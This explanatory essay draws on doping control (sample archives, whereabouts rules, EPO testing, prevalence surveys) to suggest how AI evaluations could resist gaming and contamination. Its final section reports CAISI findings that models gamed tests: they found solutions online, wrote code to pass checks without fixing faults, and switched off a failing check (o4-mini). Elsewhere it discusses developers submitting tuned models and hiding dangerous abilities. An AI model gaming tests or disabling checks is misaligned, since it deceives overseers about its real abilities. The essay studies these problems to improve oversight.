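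Escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the archive, goes further. Software suppliers already deposit source code with escrow agents, who release it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI developer could deposit an encrypted copy of its weights and split the key among five parties, so that any three could unlock the model together but any two could learn nothing. The archive would then survive if the developer went bankrupt or decided to delete its own copy. This matters more in AI than in sport because a developer would otherwise hold its own archive, whereas athletes' samples are already stored by someone else.

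### Theft and secrecy

Developers can reasonably object that every extra copy gives thieves another target. If each storage site has a 1% chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft over ten years is about 10% with one site and 18% with two. A thief could run the stolen model without its safeguards, and nobody could get it back.

Encryption and split keys greatly reduce this risk. Suppose a thief has already stolen the encrypted copy, and each of the five keyholders has a 10% chance of losing their part of the key over the decade. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least three lose theirs is under 1%. The losses might not be independent, for instance if all five rely on the same flawed software.

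The archived model is most exposed during a retest, when someone has to unlock it. Evaluators could therefore bring their tests to the developer's secure site and check the model's fingerprint before they start. The developer might see the new questions and, although it couldn't use them to improve the archived model, could train its next model on them, so evaluators would have to treat those questions as used.

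A stolen old model would be worth less to a commercial rival, but it might be just as dangerous. Instructions for making a nerve agent would still work in ten years. It would be hard to justify keeping an extra copy of a model with abilities like that outside the company, and regular proofs that the developer still has the original look like a better choice. Unfortunately, a false safety result also matters most for these models, and outsiders have the best reason to want their own copy of them.

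Developers have several reasons not to keep training records. The records contain trade secrets, and copyright owners could ask a court to order their disclosure. Privacy law can also require a developer to delete personal data. Inspecting the records on the developer's premises would protect most trade secrets, and the developer could keep a fingerprint and a description of anything it had to delete. Neither measure would stop a court from ordering disclosure. Unless the law limits how others can use archived records or requires developers to keep them, a cautious lawyer will probably advise keeping as little as possible.

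### A score now and a penalty in three years

A developer profits from an inflated score quickly, since a rival may release a better model within months. Suppose gaming a benchmark brings a developer an extra $2 million a month for six months, a total of $12 million. Evaluators could test for gaming immediately and catch 10% of cases, or retest after three years and catch 40%. The penalty deters gaming only if its expected cost to the developer, discounted to today, exceeds $12 million.

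If the company discounts future money by 10% a year, a penalty in three years counts for about 75% of its face value. At 20%, which might suit a start-up in a hurry, it counts for 58%. The company might also fail before the retest.

| Test | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
| At once, catching 10% | $120 million |
| After three years, catching 40%, discount of 10% a year | $40 million |
| The same, discount of 20% a year | $52 million |
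| The same, with a 30% chance that the company fails first | $74 million |

In this example, the later test deters more because the chance of detection quadruples, while the delay weakens the penalty's effect by a much smaller factor. If the later test caught only 12%, the immediate test would be the stronger deterrent, even for the company with the 10% discount. A retest adds little when methods haven't improved much since the original test, as with the Rio retests.

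A fine that comes late also does little to deter a manager who expects to have left with a bonus by then, unless the company can take the bonus back.

Evaluators could retest old models shortly before a developer's next big launch, much as the IOC retested Beijing and London samples before Rio. A bad result would then arrive when the developer most needed customers to believe its new scores. For a safety evaluation, though, even a year may be too long to wait. If the retest finds a dangerous ability in a model whose weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, even if it pays a fine.

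## The whereabouts rule and tests without notice

A stored sample is useful only if officials collected it while the drug was still detectable in the athlete's body. An athlete who knows the date of a test can often stop taking the drug early enough to pass. Suppose a steroid builds muscle that lasts for months but is detectable in urine for only ten days. An athlete who stops taking it two weeks before the first race will pass every test at the event. In a statement republished by the Sports Integrity Initiative, WADA said that testing only at competitions can't work because many substances leave the body quickly, while their effects last into the competition.

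Testers therefore need to reach athletes without warning, at home and in training. Since 2004 the whereabouts rule has required top athletes to say where they will be.

### What athletes have to file

The full rule applies only to a "registered testing pool", made up of the athletes whom a federation or national agency considers the highest priority. The agency must plan to test each of them at least three times a year outside competition. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Testing (IST)* sets out what they must file from 1 January 2027. By the 15th of the month before each quarter, they have to give the following details for every day of that quarter:

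- a 60-minute slot between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m., and a place where testers can find them throughout it
- the address where they will spend the night
- the main place where they plan to train.

They also file their competition schedule, a phone number and a passport-style photograph.

Testers can come at any hour, but the slot determines when an absence counts against the athlete. An athlete who isn't there during the slot has missed a test, even if testers find them and collect a sample later that day. The agency may test an athlete more often if they repeatedly make last-minute changes.

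Any combination of three missed tests or filing failures (such as sending the information late) within 12 months is a doping violation. The World Anti-Doping Agency's Code sets a two-year ban, which a panel can reduce to one year if the athlete was less at fault, but not if there is serious suspicion that the athlete was avoiding tests. Refusing or evading a test normally brings a four-year ban. *ITIA Anti-Doping Rules 2027* (Cashmill, 2026) reports that the tennis player Marketa Vondrousova received a four-year ban after not providing a sample at her home in December 2025.

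Most of this is already in force, but the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* lists several changes. Athletes will have to give their training location, and agencies must attempt at least one of the three planned tests outside the slot. A tester who can't find an athlete should normally phone in the last five minutes of the slot. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Upcoming changes to the World Anti-Doping Code* warns athletes that the call only checks whether they are where they said they would be, and that not getting a call is no defence.

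Agencies will also keep whereabouts records for ten years, because investigators increasingly use them. WADA consulted athletes about this and received more than 600 responses. Of the respondents, 32% had concerns, 43% had none and the rest were unsure.

Tennis players will lose their exemption from the daily slot during tournaments, where nobody can predict when a match will end. According to Cashmill, the sport's integrity agency will respond by moving about 80% of its registered pool into a second pool with no daily slot, and it expects to carry out about as many tests as before.

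### Two free misses

The rule allows for honest mistakes, which a doped athlete can exploit. Suppose a drug is detectable on 20% of days, and the athlete pretends to be out whenever a test would be positive. If nobody can prove the athlete was hiding, the first two missed tests in any 12 months don't lead to a ban.

| Tests on random days in 12 months | Chance of a positive if the athlete takes every test | Chance of running out of free misses |
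|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 1% |
| 6 | 74% | 10% |
| 12 | 93% | 44% |

Hiding from testers almost removes a doping athlete's risk when there are three tests a year, the minimum that agencies must plan, but it is far less safe when there are 12. Even after two misses, the athlete has reason to hide a third time, because the ban for three misses is half the standard ban for a steroid.

The table probably understates the risk of hiding, because an agency can respond to the first miss with extra tests, and an athlete who is proven to have evaded testing gets the four-year ban. But an absence outside the slot doesn't count as a missed test.

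### How much the rule deters

Few athletes seem to reach three misses, at least in Britain. In reply to a freedom of information request, UK Anti-Doping (2025) gave these figures:

| Year | Missed tests | Athletes with three missed tests in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 0 |
| 2021 | 23 | 0 |
| 2022 | 19 | 0 |
| 2023 | 19 | 0 |
| 2024 | 24 | 0 |

The figures leave out filing failures, so an athlete with two missed tests and one late filing would have broken the rule without appearing in the last column. UK Anti-Doping also didn't say how many athletes had missed two tests, or how many tests it had attempted. The zeros could mean that athletes are careful, that dopers stop short of a third missed test, or that testers rarely visit.

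There is little evidence on how much doping the rule prevents. In the 2018 statement, WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, called tests without notice one of the most powerful means of deterrence, but gave no figures. The change in tennis might provide some evidence, since many players will no longer have to give a daily slot while the amount of testing stays about the same. But the agency won't choose those players at random, and outsiders won't know who they are.

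### The privacy challenge

French athletes challenged the rule at the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that it violated their right to respect for private and family life and the home. The applicants included FNASS, a federation of athletes' unions, four players' unions, 99 professional team players and a cyclist. The 2010 French rules required athletes to give a one-hour slot between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. every day, including weekends, and punished three failures within 18 months.

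In *FNASS and Others v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights (2018) ruled unanimously that there was no violation. It accepted that the whereabouts rule affected athletes' private lives and the privacy of their homes. Van de Graaf (2018) notes that the judges called the interference "particularly intrusive" but found that the public interest justified it.

The court reasoned that doping endangers the health of professionals, and of amateurs and young people who copy them, and that it cheats rivals and spectators. It also noted that European and international bodies agreed on the need for unannounced tests. France had safeguards for athletes. Their place in the testing pool lasted one year, with a hearing before any renewal, and they could challenge both their selection and any penalty in court. They also chose the time and place of the slot. Finally, the court held that the athletes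 had not shown that tests at training grounds alone would be enough, given how briefly some drugs are detectable.

The athletes also argued that the tests were inefficient. The court replied that positive tests might be rare partly because testing deterred doping, and that if doping was endemic, the authorities had more reason to fight it. On this reasoning, few positive tests and widespread doping are both reasons to test. The judgment is therefore a good guide to what European human rights law allows, but it isn't evidence that the rule works.

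### Surprise tests of AI models

A developer that knows when a test is coming can prepare for it, too. It can submit a specially tuned version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, or tighten its safety filters for a week. Unannounced tests would make these temporary changes harder, but they wouldn't address contamination, because a model that has memorised test questions doesn't lose them over time as a body clears a drug.

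A developer can also keep a well-behaved version of its model ready for inspection all year, much as a doping athlete could send a clean identical twin to be tested. Evaluators would therefore have to check which model they were testing as well as choose when to test it.

| Whereabouts rule | Possible AI version |
|---|---|
| Quarterly filing | Quarterly register of models in training, in internal use and on sale |
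| Daily 60-minute slot | A connection to each model that evaluators can use at any time |
| Visits outside the slot | Purchases through ordinary customer accounts |
| Photograph | Fingerprint of the model's weights |
| Three failures in 12 months | A limit on refused, late or blocked requests |

The register would have to include unreleased models as well as released ones, because developers often use them internally, and one that sabotages code could do damage before its release. Testing only released models would be like testing athletes only at competitions. For a model still in training, evaluators could ask for the latest saved version, so the developer wouldn't have to stop the run.

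Athletes get a one-hour slot because they can't be expected to stay available for testing all day. A model in regular use is available at nearly any hour, so its developer would have fewer excuses for a missed test. If the developer blamed an outage for a failed request, evaluators could check whether customers had also lost service.

### Buying access like a customer

Evaluators can test a commercial model without telling its developer. If a model costs $10 per million tokens and each answer takes 2,000 tokens, asking 5,000 questions costs about $100. The evaluator also tests the service that customers use, with its current filters and hidden instructions.

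An account that sends thousands of exam questions in one night would stand out, so evaluators would have to spread the questions over many accounts and mix them with ordinary requests. The model might still recognise a test. Ordinary accounts are best for checking benchmark scores and safeguards. Refusals can hide dangerous abilities, so testing for those requires access that only the developer can give.

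An evaluator with both kinds of access can check whether they lead to the same model. Suppose the model supplied for testing gets 80% of questions right and the one on sale gets 77%. With 1,000 questions each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.8 points, so the 3-point gap would be only weak evidence that the models differ. With 10,000 questions each, the typical gap would be 0.6 points, and the 3-point gap would be strong evidence.

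Comparing the text of the answers is often more sensitive. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from companies selling access to Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. The answers differed statistically at 11 of 31 services. As with fingerprints, a mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as compression.

### Counting refusals

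Copying the three-failure rule unchanged would be too lenient on developers. A developer might release only a few important models a year, and it could, without penalty, refuse tests of the two it was most worried about. A short delay could also be enough to postpone a test until after the model's launch.

After a refusal, the model could instead count as untested, so the developer couldn't advertise a score or claim a safety pass for it. The refusal would also go on the developer's record, and a third within 12 months would itself be a violation. As with a missing archive, the penalty should be at least as heavy as the penalty for failing. Evaluators would need to set a deadline for each request, since otherwise a developer could delay for months without refusing.

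### Making the questions unpredictable

Surprise timing is less useful if the developer already knows what the test will contain. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on everything that matters to society, but has tests for only some of it. The developer wants the highest possible score, and may know about other important tasks. A "task" can be a single question or a whole benchmark.

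The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then trains its model, and the evaluator tests it. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed list that leaves out some of the tasks that matter cannot guarantee the best model for society.

If the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random, the developer does best by maximising its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The developer may then train on tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because it doesn't know they are missing from the list.

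The result depends on what the developer believes will be tested. Suppose maths, coding, medical advice and help in Swahili each deserve 25% of the weight, but the evaluator has tests only for maths and coding. A developer that guesses which tests exist will ignore the other two areas. If it instead thinks the chances of being tested on the four areas are 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, it has reason to work on all of them.

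Truong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much society can lose:

loss ≤ 4B × D

B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task. D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the developer's beliefs and the true weights. In the example, D is 0.2, so the loss could be as much as 80% of B. This guarantee is weak, and it adds nothing once D reaches 0.25, because no loss can exceed B anyway. The argument that secrecy encourages broader training is more convincing than the guarantee.

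Secrecy also wears off. In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator draws k tasks in each round and the developer sees them afterwards. If the developer's beliefs were right at the start, the limit on the loss after t rounds is

4B × kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 tasks and four drawn each time, the limit after ten rounds is 36% of B. With 20 drawn each time, it is already above B. But scores based on four tasks are much noisier, with about five times the variance.

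The evaluator can recover by finding and filling gaps in its tests faster than the developer learns what the tests contain. User complaints and failure reports would help it find the gaps. Truong and colleagues simulated this with results from 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They described the questions by eight underlying skills and let the evaluator test only four. Under random testing, developers that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks of their own came close to the best result for society. When the evaluator published its tasks, the result stayed well below the best, no matter how many it published. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never updated its tests, but rose and then fell if it did.

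No real developer took part in the simulation. New tests are also slow to add. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. Private tests are harder for the public to check, so a developer with a bad score might reasonably question whether the test was fair. One remedy would be to publish each set of questions after use and replace it.

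Among safety tests, random testing looks most useful for those that measure behaviour. Anthropic found that training on cases like the test could improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. A developer that couldn't predict the cases would have more reason to train for good conduct in general. But the game assumes that developers always want high scores, so it doesn't cover a developer that wants a low score to hide a dangerous ability.

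### What the law allows

The European Union has part of such a system, because a notification rule in its AI Act works as a partial register. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's online interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.

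But the request must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline, so the developer knows that a test is coming. The Act also excludes much research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, so it is open to dispute whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Commission can buy an ordinary account without such a request, though, and could compare the model on sale with the one the developer provides.

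The main US state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California's summaries are a little like athletes' whereabouts filings, but neither law gives the state a general right to test a model.

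### Cost, secrecy and security

Developers would have reasonable objections to surprise tests, including their cost. Tests in which a model works for hours with tools are much more expensive than simple question sets. If one costs $50,000 and evaluators run it monthly on ten developers' models, the total is $6 million a year. The leading developers could easily afford that, but most outside evaluators could not. The tennis agency's solution, a small pool with heavy duties and a larger one with lighter duties, would also suit AI. The few companies that train the most capable models would have the heavy duties, such as keeping a connection open all night, and university groups would not.

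A register would also reveal what each company was training and roughly when it might launch, which would be valuable to rivals and investors. Athletes face a similar problem, since a record of where famous athletes sleep could help stalkers and burglars. WADA's standard requires agencies to keep the information strictly confidential and limits who may see it, and an AI register could have the same restrictions. But keeping records longer increases the risk of a leak, and ten years would be hard to justify for launch plans that are out of date within months.

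Security is the most serious objection to tests without notice. If a company gives strangers access to an unreleased model at short notice, a thief can more easily pose as an evaluator. Most of this risk is avoidable, because only the timing has to be a surprise. The company and the evaluator can agree in advance on the people, the secure room and the login. Evaluators who already work inside the company could start a test within the hour.

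This would not remove the risk for a model that can help make weapons, because someone still has to run it without its safeguards and read the answers. As with retests of archived models, these tests should probably take place at the developer's site, with new questions each time. The evaluator would choose the date and take away only the scores.

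## Detection against evasion: EPO in sport, leaked test questions in AI

Surprise visits are of little use if the laboratory can't recognise the drug. Sports bodies banned erythropoietin (EPO) in 1990 but had no test for it until 2000 (Dragcevic, Jaksic and colleagues, 2025, *The effect of doping, anti-doping measures, and sociological factors*). EPO is a hormone from the kidneys that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Drug companies make a copy for patients with anaemia, and endurance athletes take it to keep going for longer.

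### A limit on blood thickness

When officials couldn't detect EPO, they measured its effect on haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells. *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* describes a "no-start" rule in cycling and skiing, which kept anyone with a haematocrit above 50% out of the race. Berentsen notes that cycling set the limit at 47% for women, and that the rule was officially meant to protect riders' health. A rider over the limit was declared "temporarily unfit" for at least 15 days. Berentsen suspected that the cycling union chose this wording to avoid lawsuits, because a high reading didn't prove doping. The most famous rider excluded under the rule was Marco Pantani, who was leading the 1999 Giro d'Italia when officials removed him on the next-to-last day.

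The 50% haematocrit limit stopped some clean athletes and let many doped ones through. According to Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, about 10% of elite male rowers naturally have a haematocrit above 51%. The limit did cap the amount of doping, but dopers adjusted their doses to stay just under it. A rider with a natural level of 42% could raise it by eight points, while a rival at 49% could raise it by only one.

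### The urine test and smaller doses

The first direct test for manufactured EPO came in 2000. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* explains that the test distinguished it from the natural hormone by its electric charge. A later version separates the two mainly by size.

For a test that could end careers, there was surprisingly little public evidence of how well it worked. Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, ran a randomised trial with 48 trained cyclists. Half received weekly EPO injections for eight weeks and half received a placebo. An accredited laboratory in Ghent then analysed their urine without knowing who had received what. The newer test caught 63.8% of the samples from doped riders and the older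 one 58.6%. Those averages depend on when the researchers took the samples, because timing made an enormous difference:

| Days since last injection | Share of doped riders the newer test caught |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 to 6 | 95–100% |
| 7 | about 50% |
| 11 | 29% |
| 13 | 0% |

Red blood cells live for about 120 days, so a rider who stopped taking EPO two weeks before a race could pass the test and still have the extra cells. Racing may also have interfered with the test. Six riders who tested positive before a race up Mont Ventoux did not test positive after it, about eight hours later.

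The newer test also flagged seven samples from riders on the placebo, but a second analysis cleared them all. Laboratories try to catch every suspicious sample in the first round and avoid false accusations in the second, which means that some dopers go unpunished because of that caution.

According to *Altitude and Erythropoietin* (Saugy, Schmoutz and Botrè, 2022), athletes may at first have taken 30 to 350 units of EPO per kilogram of body weight. After the urine test arrived, they quickly switched to roughly 10 to 25 units, or even to "micro-doses" of 5 to 10, which are harder to detect. Others could avoid the test by storing their own blood and putting it back before a race. In 2006, Spanish police found bags of preserved blood, along with EPO and steroids, in the Operación Puerto investigation.

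### The athlete's own history

The biological passport went back to measuring effects, but replaced the single limit for everyone with a separate range for each athlete. Cycling began using it in 2009. It records blood values over several years and flags changes that an athlete's ordinary variation doesn't explain.

In a simplified example, suppose men average 150 grams of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, per litre of blood. Individual averages vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10, and each man's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 5. At a man's first test, the range that covers 99% of clean readings is 121 to 179. Once many tests have established that his own average is 145, the range narrows to about 132 to 158. A reading of 165 would have passed at the first test but would now be flagged. The real software also allows for sex,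 age, ethnic origin, type of sport and time spent at altitude.

The passport tracks combinations of values too. One of them, the OFF-score, is

H − 60√R

where H is haemoglobin in grams per litre and R is the percentage of red cells that are newly made. A clean athlete with 150 grams and 1% new cells scores 90. Suppose EPO then raises his haemoglobin to 165. When he stops taking it, his body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones. If R falls to 0.4%, his score jumps to 127. So the very trick that defeats the urine test, stopping well before the race, leaves a pattern in the blood.

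Dragčević and colleagues describe how, after a flag, three experts review the athlete's illnesses, travel and altitude training before deciding whether doping is the likely cause. A flag alone isn't enough to convict an athlete, because the chance of a false one adds up over a career. If each reading has a 1% chance of falling outside the range by accident, an athlete with 43 readings has a 35% chance of at least one false flag.

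That is roughly the situation in *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence*, an article that defends a banned athlete. Two of 43 haemoglobin readings fell outside the athlete's own range, one of them after a legal blood donation. The article stresses that every reading was normal for the general population. This is a weak defence because the passport is meant to find suspicious changes within the normal range. The blood donation is a better argument, though it explains only one of the two readings.

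### Did the passport reduce doping?

The passport worked well in the Dutch trial. Heuberger and colleagues sent the riders' blood profiles to two evaluators, who each caught 21 of the 23 doped riders. One evaluator also suspected a rider on the placebo. But the researchers had to build their own version of the software, and they took blood about every two weeks. The doped riders also started on 5,000 units of EPO a week, which for someone who weighs 75 kilograms is 67 units per kilogram, or about seven to thirteen times a micro-dose.

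Micro-doses are much harder to detect. Saugy and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and found that the effects of micro-doses on the blood are hard to distinguish from those of altitude training, which is legal. In one study they cite, 64% of 14 runners at 2,800 metres had abnormal passport values.

Athletics adopted the passport in 2011, and Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, looked for a fall in blood doping afterwards. They had blood samples from all competitors at the 2011 and 2013 world championships. For the endurance athletes, they compared the distribution of a combined blood score with those of two simulated groups, one clean and one in which everybody took low doses of EPO. The closer the real distribution was to the doped one, the higher the estimated prevalence of doping. The estimates were 18% in 2011 and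 15% in 2013, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also corrected for a general drop in the 2013 scores, which they attributed to measurement error. If a fall in doping caused part of that drop, the correction would have hidden some of the fall.

Dragcevic, Jaksic and colleagues counted how many of the fastest times ever run in six events came in each year from 1968 to 2023. The years with the blood passport had significantly fewer top times in only one event, the women's 800 metres. A second passport, introduced for steroids in 2014, coincided with fewer top times in three events. These results deserve little weight, because the model probably reflects other things that changed in those years. It links the years of undetectable EPO to 46 times as many top times in the women's 100 metres, a sprint in which oxygen supply matters little, but shows no significant link in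 the men's 5,000 metres, where EPO ought to help a great deal.

*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* counts more than 180 violations caught by the passport since 2009, and suggests that athletes now dope in smaller amounts. This reduction may be the passport's main achievement. In the studies that Saugy and colleagues reviewed, EPO raised haemoglobin on average 1.7 times as much as altitude exposure did, so an athlete limited to micro-doses may gain little more from the drug than from a legal altitude training camp.

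### How much doping do tests miss?

About 0.7% to 1.2% of samples test positive, while most estimates of the share of athletes who dope lie between 5% and 18%, according to *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*. If 10% of the athletes tested are doping and 1% of samples are positive, tests of doping athletes come back positive about one time in ten.

As the European Court of Human Rights noted, positive tests may also be rare because testing deters doping. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that athletes in the sports the US agency considers riskiest did not report more doping than other athletes, possibly because the agency tests them more.

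The highest well-known estimates of doping come from a survey of 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the world athletics championships in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Rolf Ulrich and colleagues, 2018) estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the first event and 57.1% at the second had doped in the past year. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, 0.5% and 3.6% of official tests at the same events were positive.

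Few athletes would admit to doping if somebody could trace the answer to them. The survey therefore used randomised response. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact wording. Each athlete silently thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell on the 1st to the 10th of a month, the athlete answered question A, which asked whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete answered question B, which asked whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or a no, and couldn't tell which question it answered.

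They could still work out the total. Out of 1,000 athletes, about 330 will get question A, and about half of those, 165, will say yes. The other 670 get the doping question. If 457 athletes say yes altogether, then about 292 of those answers must be admissions of doping, and 292 out of 670 is 43.6%. As a formula:

prevalence = (share who say yes − 0.165) / 0.67

The method only works if people follow the instructions. Athletes who tap yes or no at random affect the result as if half of them were dopers, so careless answers pull the estimate towards 50%. Athletes who dope and say no anyway pull it down.

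The main criticism comes from *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022). Andrea Petróczi also co-wrote the original paper and had helped invent a second method that the team tried at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so the average count should have been 2 if nobody had doped and higher if anybody had. The actual averages were 1.80 and 1.95, which would imply a negative doping rate.

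Petróczi and colleagues concluded that many athletes had not followed the instructions. Their model, which allows for a group that picks one of the low answers at random, estimates doping at 21.2% at the world championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. They also report that 19 studies using indirect methods produced estimates from 0% to 58%, most of them below 25%. When James and colleagues tried both methods on one group of athletes, the birthday question gave 55.4% and the counting method 12.8%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the methods.

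Ulrich and colleagues reasonably reply that the counting method also estimated that only 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games used dietary supplements such as vitamins, when other research puts the figure at around 70%. They think athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. Their own model allows for this and estimates from the same answers that at least 37% and 40% of athletes doped. Neither model fits the data better at both events, so the counts can't show which is right.

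Random tapping doesn't explain the high figure of 43.6% either. If the true rate at the world championships had been 21.2% and 32% of athletes had tapped at random, the survey would have shown about 30%. To reach 43.6%, 78% of athletes would have had to tap at random.

The original team's cautious estimate, that at least 30% of athletes at the world championships had doped, seems reasonable but isn't certain. The blood study by Faiss and colleagues gives it some independent support. It found that 18% of endurance athletes at the same championships were blood doping, and its method couldn't detect steroids or other drugs. Even the critics' estimate of 21.2% is about 40 times the share of positive tests.

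### What contamination detectors see

AI auditors who look for leaked test questions are often in the same position as cycling officials in the 1990s, who had no direct test for EPO. They can't inspect the training data of most leading models, so they look for the effects of contamination on the model. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
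| Search the training data for test questions | Wording so common that a match means nothing | Reworded or translated questions |
| Ask the model to finish a test question | An ending that is easy to guess | Answers learned without the exact words |
| Look for unusual confidence in the test's text | Comparison text with a different style or date | A few leaked questions among many |
| Change the order of questions or answers | A model that is merely sensitive to layout | Questions that leaked in another order |
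| Compare scores on old and fresh questions | Fresh questions that are harder | Strong models with little left to gain |

Only the first method needs the training data. In the second, an auditor gives the model the first half of a question and checks whether it continues the question word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) studies the errors of such tests and cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models completed text they had not explicitly trained on. The missing part is easier to guess when it is shorter.

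Confidence tests use the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next word. A model tends to give higher probabilities to the words in text it was trained on than to those in other text. But training on one document once among billions has only a tiny effect on these probabilities. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues found such methods barely better than chance on large language models at realistic scales.

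Order tests can give firmer evidence. Benchmark files list their questions in a fixed order, which is usually arbitrary. In 2023 Oren and colleagues proposed comparing the probability a model gives to the published order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions. A model that had never seen the file would give the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles only 1% of the time. Changing the order of the answers to each question is less conclusive, because a drop in accuracy could mean that the model memorised the letter of the correct answer or just that it tends to choose a particular letter. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that Gupta and colleagues found that reordering the answers alone could lower accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%.

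The best-known comparison of old and fresh questions is GSM1k. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems to match the popular benchmark GSM8K and tested models on both sets. Sharma and Chopra report that some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest because leading models easily solve problems at this level, which also makes the method less able to detect leaks. Suppose each test has 1,000 questions and a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the old ones. If it can solve 70% of the questions without the leak, it will score 76% on the old test, and the six-point gap is clearly larger than the random error. If it can solve 95%, it gains only one point, which is about the size of the random error.

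A large gap can have causes other than leaked questions. Sharma and Chopra gave five models 80 programming problems. The best model solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five deliberately bizarre languages, one of which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. This is good evidence that the models depended on familiar languages, but little evidence that they had seen the problems before, since a human Python programmer would struggle too.

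### How often the detectors are right

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* reports that Zarzecki and colleagues (2026) audited 25 models for leaked test questions and got only 201 of 335 outcomes right, or 60%. The paper separates two problems that people often confuse. Some audits are invalid because the supposedly clean text they use for comparison differs from the test in ways unrelated to the leak. Others are too small to detect the leak.

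The second problem is that small leaks are hard to detect. Suppose that leaking a question raises a model's confidence score on it by half a standard deviation, and that the auditor knows exactly what a clean score looks like. If every question leaked, the auditor needs about 25 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If only 5% of the questions leaked, the auditor needs about 10,000, which is more than most benchmarks contain. An audit of 500 questions that finds nothing is therefore little evidence against a small leak, and auditors should report the size of the smallest leak they could have detected.

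A clean result can also go out of date, because a benchmark that is clean now may appear in later training data (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). The paper recommends that auditors record the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training data cutoff, along with their access and false-alarm rate.

Developers can evade detection more easily than honest auditors can detect contamination. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* cites one study in which evasion took little effort, and another that extends the finding to models that reason at length before answering. Mild contamination is the hardest to detect, as micro-doses are in EPO testing.

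### Cheating during the test

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the most trusted test of AI programming. It gives a model a real bug from an open-source project and runs automatic checks on the model's fix. But the human fixes are public. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct fixes.

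A model can also find the answers while it takes the test. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on this for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models. They define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. The model's intentions don't matter under this definition, much as an athlete's don't under strict liability.

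CAISI searched its old test records for cases in which cheating had produced a successful answer:

| Test | What the models did | Share of records, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found solutions on the web | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code to satisfy the checks without fixing the fault | 0.2% |
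| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to disable a server, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a fault that made an internal check fail, but it switched off the check instead.

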